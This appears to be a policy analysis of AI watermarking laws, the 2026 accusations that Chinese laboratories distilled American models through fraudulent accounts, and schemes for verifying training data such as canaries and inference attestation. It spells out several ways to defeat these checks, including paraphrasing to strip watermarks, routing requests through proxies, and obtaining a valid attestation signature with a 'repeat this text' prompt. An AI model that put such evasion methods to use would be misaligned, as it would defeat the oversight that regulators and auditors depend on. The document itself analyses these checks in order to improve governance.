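California regulates marking and training in separate statutes. The AI Transparency Act, SB 942, requires large providers to put hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. The disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" where technically feasible. Unlike the EU's marking duty, the statute does not cover text. A 2025 amendment postponed its start from January 1 to August 2, 2026.

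The other Californian law, AB 2013, has applied since January 1, 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets online, including whether the data contains copyrighted or personal information. The law sets up no procedure for checking whether the summary is true, and a developer can't satisfy it by adding hidden disclosures to its images.

China's labelling measures, which took effect on September 1, 2025, require visible labels on certain AI-generated content and hidden labels in file metadata. Training falls under separate rules from 2023, which require developers of public generative AI services to use lawfully sourced data. During an official inspection, a developer must explain the source, scale and type of its training data to the authorities, whereas AB 2013 relies on a public statement.

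### Marking as symbolic compliance

*Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* argues that companies can use watermarks to appear accountable without being accountable. Announcing a watermark is cheap and earns a company goodwill, but providing one that outsiders can properly test is expensive and risky. If the company publishes its detector, people can use it to learn how to remove or forge the mark. If it restricts the detector, it has to build a secure system for deciding who gets access. A company that marks its output before its rivals do may also lose customers to them. Uuk's newsletter describes another incentive for weak marks. In it, Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge points to evidence that people engage much less with media once they know AI made it.

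The paper supports its argument with a small test. The researchers generated five texts with the SynthID-Text watermark, then had GPT-4o, another company's model, paraphrase and summarise each one. The detector found the watermark in four of the five originals but in none of the paraphrases or summaries.

Five texts are too few to estimate a detection rate, and even the originals scored close to the threshold. The ten negative results also aren't exactly errors, since GPT-4o chose the new words without the key. But the test shows how easily someone can remove a mark, which matters if a law relies on marks to trace where content came from.

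The paper proposes a remedy in three layers:

1. Technical requirements: companies submit their watermarks to a shared set of tests, such as paraphrasing, translation and image compression, and a public register records the results. To get full marks on the paper's trial scorecard, a detector would need a false-positive rate below 0.1 per cent on human writing.
2. Independent audits: approved auditors test each system before release, at intervals afterwards and after any serious failure. They send content to the detector without seeing the key. The company can commit to its settings in advance by publishing a hash, so that it can't quietly change them.
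3. Enforcement: systems need a certificate before companies can use them in sensitive areas such as elections and education. A company that fails or refuses an audit faces fines, restrictions or public listing.

The paper accepts that this would slow companies down, especially small ones, and require new institutions. It also notes that open-source developers could strip out the marking and that countries' rules may conflict.

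EU law has since addressed part of this criticism. It now requires marking, and signatories to the code must provide detectors and make them work together by a deadline. But the code allows internal benchmarks and makes independent testing optional, so the first two layers are still mostly missing.

Building all three would make watermarks more trustworthy but would provide no evidence about training, because every test in the scheme concerns the mark. A regulator that could point to a certified watermark, a public register and a record of fines might also feel less pressure to examine how developers trained their models. The paper warns that watermarking could become "a symbolic substitute for the more demanding components of effective AI regulation".

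Defenders of the marking rules can reply that the EU introduced marking to inform the public about content, and that critics should judge it by that aim. The European Commission's *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026) supports this, describing the purpose as helping people recognise AI-generated content and reducing deception. The code also treats a marking system as effective when people can access and understand its detection results. A mark that helps a reader identify a fabricated photograph serves that purpose, even if nobody knows what data the image generator was trained on.

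This is a good reply to anyone who calls marking a failure because it reveals nothing about training, but a weaker one to the complaint about symbolic compliance, because a mark that is easy to remove also informs the public badly. Text is the hardest case, since the code lets companies withhold their text detectors from ordinary readers, the people the marks are meant to inform.

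## Combining output signals with checks on training

In 2026, American companies and officials accused several Chinese laboratories of distilling American models without permission. The accusations concern how the laboratories trained their models, but nearly all the published evidence is about who was using the American models. Output watermarks could have helped connect that use to the laboratories' training, but they played almost no part.

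### The 2026 accusations

In a February 12 memo to a congressional committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work, according to the news site TechInformed. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it said the laboratories had used proxy services that resell access. In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of having another 28.8 million exchanges with Claude between April 22 and June 5, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

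The White House also accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model after the company released Kimi K3 on July 16. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, as defending "legitimate AI distillation" but calling "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" unacceptable. The two sides therefore disagree about permission and concealment, not about whether developers may use distillation at all.

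In a joint advisory issued on September 8, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They also named specific models, alleging, for example, that Moonshot had used Fable 5's output to train Kimi K3. The agencies called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. Stan (2026) points out in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* that this figure had helped convince markets that a leading model could be built cheaply.

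Two days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) named seven laboratories. The table gives the number of exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributed to each.

| Laboratory | February statement | September statement |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
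| Zhipu (Z.AI) | Not named | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure |

These are minimum counts over different periods. Alibaba's June and September figures cover some of the same weeks, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, describes the figures published up to June as allegations by the provider that nobody has independently verified.

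TechInformed reported that the three laboratories accused in February had not replied publicly. China's Ministry of Commerce did respond to the accusation about Kimi K3, denying that Chinese companies had distilled American models and arguing that distillation is common in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. The German broadcaster DW reports that the Chinese government complained of "AI hegemonism" and told the United States to stop threatening sanctions. In September, the ministry said the accusations had no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that some independent researchers were also unconvinced in July, citing a lack of evidence, and that some credited the model's technical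 innovations.

### Three claims in one accusation

The accusation that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude involves three claims: that Moonshot obtained Claude's outputs, that it trained K3 on them, and that this training made K3 substantially different from what it would otherwise have been.

| Claim | Evidence the accusers cite | What would test it better |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory obtained the outputs | Accounts, payments, IP addresses, request metadata, government intelligence | A neutral expert's review of the logs |
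| It trained the model on them | Prompts suited to producing training data, and the timing of requests | A training transcript, or a trace of a watermark key |
| The training shaped the model | Similar capabilities | A comparison with a copy trained without the outputs |

The evidence that the laboratories obtained Claude's outputs is the strongest. Anthropic says that it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, and that metadata in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. Such details would be hard to explain innocently, but outsiders have to trust Anthropic's account of its logs. Shared proxy services also make it difficult to tell who sent which requests. For example, Anthropic found that some accounts in Alibaba's network were passing on requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi as well.

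Several details suggest that the laboratories meant to train on the outputs. Alibaba added the same instruction to every request, making Claude write out its reasoning between tags before answering, a format well suited to fine-tuning. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, which is close to direct evidence of training. However, a laboratory may collect text and then discard it, and none of these details shows which exchanges were used to train which finished model. Anthropic says that Alibaba's exchanges with Claude were used to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but does not explain how it knows.

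The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much text a laboratory trained on. Zhipu used most of its 3.4 million exchanges to clean up material it had already collected, and in February Anthropic described DeepSeek using Claude to grade answers. Grading can influence a student model without giving it any of Claude's text to imitate.

The agencies list the American models that DeepSeek distilled "to train their R1 and V3 models" between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Neither could have helped train the original R1, which came out in early 2025. The agencies may have had later versions in mind, but they do not say so.

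Moonshot could have trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5's output, as claimed, but only in a late stage, because Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 37 days before Moonshot released K3. A late stage can still matter a great deal, since developers have transferred advanced abilities with as few as 1,000 examples. But Anthropic's September account of Moonshot describes requests that went mostly to its Opus models and does not mention Fable. The government may have other evidence, but Kratsios said only "We have information", according to Asia Times.

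The evidence that distillation shaped the Chinese models is the weakest. SCSP cites scores of 163 for Fable 5 and 158 for Kimi K3 on an index combining many benchmarks, but warns that benchmarks alone cannot separate Chinese engineering progress from gains due to distillation. Anthropic says its own research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected, which makes a substantial effect plausible. Measuring the effect would require repeating part of K3's training without Claude's outputs and comparing the results, and only Moonshot has the data and code to do that.

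### Watermarks in the dispute

In July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Fox Business that the government was "finding watermarks" of American language models "on many of the Chinese models". He named no model, key or test in the remarks Asia Times quoted, so nobody can check the claim from them.

Bessent was probably not referring to Claude's text watermark. According to Chang and colleagues, it appears in text from Claude models released from August 2026 onwards, and Anthropic has since extended it to some older models. Kimi K3 was already out by August, and all the exchanges in the September figures dated from July or earlier. OpenAI did not announce its text watermark until October. But Google was marking Gemini's text in 2024, and the agencies list Gemini models among those that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax distilled. If the text those companies obtained carried the mark, Google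 could test their models for a trace of its key. Bessent may also have used the word loosely, perhaps to mean that some Chinese models write like American ones or call themselves Claude.

Neither of Anthropic's statements cites a watermark as evidence, and the executive summary of the agencies' advisory does not mention one.

For distillation after August 2026, Anthropic could look for a trace of its watermark key in the suspect model, and giving suspected accounts a separate key would strengthen that evidence. A trace of the ordinary key might come from Claude's answers on public web pages. A trace of a key used only for 5,000 suspicious accounts would be much harder to explain that way. It would connect the account logs to the finished model, which neither kind of evidence can do alone. The trace would still not prove that the laboratory that trained the model had controlled the accounts,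 because the laboratory could have bought the text. Some proxy services save their customers' exchanges and sell them, and Anthropic says SenseTime bought transcripts from such vendors.

Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their customers' requests to Claude and presenting Claude's answers as their own. Someone who tests Kimi through Moonshot's service may therefore be testing Claude, and a test for distillation could give a positive result even if Kimi had never trained on Claude's text.

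An ordinary watermark detector can help distinguish forwarded answers from distillation. It should find Claude's mark in forwarded answers, because Claude wrote them, but it finds little in a student model's own writing. A tester could therefore run the ordinary detector first and, if it finds nothing, run the test for distillation. This could still miss selective forwarding. Anthropic says that DeepSeek singled out requests from certain coding tools, so a tester who used the ordinary chat page might never receive a forwarded answer. If a developer publishes its model's weights, the tester can avoid this problem by running the model independently.

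### Screening many models

Output tests cost much less than auditing a training run, so a regulator could use them to decide which models to audit. Suppose it has 100 models to check, and 10 of them were trained on a watermarked model's outputs without permission. The first two rows of the table use the detection rates that Chang and colleagues measured with one-token and three-token windows, at a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent. The last row uses an invented detection rate of 5 per cent to represent laboratories that dilute or rewrite the watermarked text.

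| Detection rate | Distilled models flagged | Other models flagged | Chance that an unflagged model is distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 79 per cent | 7.9 | 0.09 | 2.3 per cent |
| 45 per cent | 4.5 | 0.09 | 5.8 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 0.5 | 0.09 | 9.6 per cent |

At the highest detection rate, the regulator would flag about 8 models, and about 99 per cent of the flags would be correct. An unflagged model would still have about a 2 per cent chance of being distilled, or about 6 per cent at the middle rate. The chance before the test was 10 per cent, and at the lowest rate a negative result would barely reduce it.

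Flags are less reliable when distillation is rare. If only 10 of 10,000 models were distilled, the same test would flag about 8 of them and 10 others, so more than half its flags would be wrong. The false-positive rate also varies from key to key, which is another reason to treat a flag as grounds for an audit rather than as proof.

Suppose the regulator can carry out 20 audits. If it chose the models at random, it would audit 2 of the 10 distilled models on average. If it audited the 8 flagged models and 12 of the others, it would audit about 8.2 distilled models on average at the highest detection rate, but only about 2.4 at the lowest. It should keep some random audits in any case. Otherwise, a laboratory that knew how to evade the output test could be fairly sure that nobody would check its training records.

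### Asking for the training records

A trace of a watermark key is a good reason to ask for a training transcript, because it gives the auditor something specific to look for. The company that owns the key could give a neutral auditor the text it served to suspected accounts, and the auditor could search the laboratory's training data for it. If the text is there, the auditor can see how much the laboratory used and at what stage of training. The auditor might also find an innocent explanation, such as a public dataset that the laboratory downloaded without knowing where it came from.

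A search for exact matches would miss a lot because, according to Anthropic, Zhipu cleaned and standardised the reasoning it had collected before using it. The auditor would also need to look for similar passages, and would need a secure place to do so. Anthropic says the forwarded conversations contain names, passwords and company documents belonging to the Chinese laboratories' customers, so neither side could publish its records.

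An output test can also catch a false transcript, which is useful because a replay checks only the data that the laboratory has declared. If a model carries a clear trace of the key but its declared training data contains no text from the teacher, the transcript is probably incomplete, or the laboratory started from a model that already carried the trace. The auditor could then ask for the starting model's records.

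The harder problem is making a laboratory hand over its records. In the European Union, a trace that contradicted a developer's public training summary would give the European Commission a concrete reason to request documents. In the dispute over Kimi K3, no court or inspector with authority over both Anthropic and Moonshot has examined the evidence. The United States threatened sanctions instead. Moonshot could answer the accusation more convincingly by letting a neutral auditor see K3's training records. Anthropic could let an auditor see its account logs, though both companies would risk exposing trade secrets.

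### Markers that test a declared dataset

A verifier can check for undeclared training data without waiting for one company to accuse another. It can plant random markers, such as canaries, in places where a developer might collect data, and keep a dated record of them. After training, the verifier tests the model for the markers and compares the results with the developer's declared sources. A marker that turns up in the model but not in the declared data suggests that the declaration is incomplete.

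Suppose the verifier marks 20 sources and the developer secretly uses five of them. If the verifier's test detects each of those five markers half the time, and the results are independent, it will detect at least one in about 97 per cent of cases (1 − 0.5⁵). With a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent for each marker, an honest developer would face about a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm across all 20. The chance of detection would fall to 50 per cent if the developer secretly used only one marked source, and to zero if it used only unmarked sources.

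The verifier can measure how well the test works on a particular model by checking whether it detects the sources the developer has declared. If the developer declares ten marked sources and the test detects only one, the detection rate is probably nearer 10 per cent than 50. The chance of catching at least one of five undeclared sources would then fall to about 41 per cent. This check is useful because detection rates from laboratory experiments may not apply to a commercial model.

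A dishonest developer could still treat its undeclared data differently, for example by paraphrasing it to destroy the markers while leaving the declared data alone. The measured detection rate would then be too high. The verifier would also have to keep the markers secret and regularly add new ones, since developers can use any test it explains in public to work out what to remove.

### From an answer to a training record

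Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer might want to know how the developer trained the model that wrote it. A watermark usually identifies only the developer, so they also need to know exactly which weights produced the answer.

Secure hardware can provide that information through inference attestation. Inference means running a finished model, and the attestation is a signed statement about one answer. A complete system could work like this:

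1. A verifier audits a model's training transcript and publishes the result beside a hash of the finished weights.
2. When the company loads the model to serve customers, the secure hardware hashes the weights and the software that runs them.
3. For each answer, the hardware signs a statement containing the hash of the weights and software, together with hashes of the prompt and the answer.
4. The reader checks the signature with the hardware maker's public key, then looks up the weights in the verifier's register.

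If the company switched models, the hash would change and the reader would find no matching entry. The reader should also check the hash of the prompt. Otherwise the company could get an answer from another model, give it to its own audited model with the instruction "repeat this text", and get a valid signature.

| Step in the chain | Watermark | Inference attestation | Transcript audit |
|---|---|---|---|
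| From the text to a company's system | Probable | Yes, if the text is unchanged | No |
| From the text to exact weights | No | Yes, if the text is unchanged | No |
| From the weights to how the developer trained them | No | No | Yes, within the limits of the audit |

Neither a watermark nor attestation can link a model's weights to its training record. Attestation can reliably prove which weights produced an answer, which makes an audit easier to use because the reader knows that the audited model is the one that answered. Without an audit, the reader would still know nothing about how the developer trained that model.

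Watermarks survive copying and light editing better than signed statements. A journalist who found a watermarked passage online could ask the AI company to search its signed records for the original answer. The company could do this only if it had kept the text, because a hash of the original would not match an edited copy. Customers might object to the company keeping their conversations.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) grades 20 ways of overseeing AI models while they are in use. Fifteen already rely on commercial technology, but they are only that ready if the company cooperates. Ansari lists ways a company serving a model could cheat, including subverting attestation and lying about which model is running. None of the 20 methods is adequate against a company backed by a powerful state's resources. An attested answer from an ordinary cloud service could therefore be good evidence for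 a customer but weak evidence for a rival government.

Updates would also create work, because any change to the weights produces a new hash. A developer that fine-tunes its model every week would need a new entry in the register every week. For each update, the auditor could check only the new training and link it to the earlier record.

### When partial checks add up

Critics can object that weak checks do more harm than good. A regulator may treat a clean watermark test as proof of honest training and stop investigating, even though the test would have missed most violations. Supporters can reply that inspectors in other fields also rely on imperfect checks, and that a cheater has to evade every check.

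The reply is right if the checks fail independently. If check i catches a violation with probability dᵢ, the chance that at least one of n checks catches it is

1 − (1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)…(1 − dₙ)

Suppose an output test catches 45 per cent of unauthorised distillation, account monitoring catches 50 per cent and random transcript audits catch 30 per cent. If the checks are independent, together they catch about 81 per cent (1 − 0.55 × 0.5 × 0.7). Some independence is plausible for distillation, because different tricks defeat different checks. Paraphrasing the teacher's text weakens an output test but doesn't affect the account logs. A laboratory that buys transcripts from a reseller stays out of those logs, but the text it buys still carries the watermark. False alarms also add up. Three independent checks, each with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, would wrongly flag nearly 3 per cent of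 honest laboratories.

Combining checks fails when one trick defeats several of them at once. If a laboratory distils a model and keeps it for internal use, output testers have nothing to examine, whether they are looking for watermarks, canaries or memorised passages. Even ten such tests on the laboratory's public model would not reveal the secret one, and neither would an audit of the public model's training transcript. The regulator would need other evidence, such as an account of the laboratory's chips or a report from a member of staff.

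Evidence that supports an accusation needs the same care, because two reports may rest on the same data. The September advisory and Anthropic's statements seem to support each other, but Anthropic said in February that it was sharing technical indicators with the authorities, so the advisory may draw on them. The agencies also describe the distillation of other companies' models, so they evidently had more than Anthropic's data, though how much more is unclear. Suppose a reader thinks an accusation is 50 per cent likely to be true, and considers each report five times as likely to appear if the accusation is true as if it is false. Two independent reports would raise the reader's confidence to 96 per cent, but two reports based on the same logs should raise it to only 83 per cent.

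Adding a weak check can also make oversight worse if the regulator cuts back a stronger one to do so. Suppose transcript audits catch 80 per cent of violations, and the regulator scales them back until they catch only 60 per cent, then adds an output test that catches 45 per cent. Even if the two checks are independent, together they catch 78 per cent, slightly less than the 80 per cent that the audits caught before. The output test would have to catch more than half of all violations to improve on the original audits.
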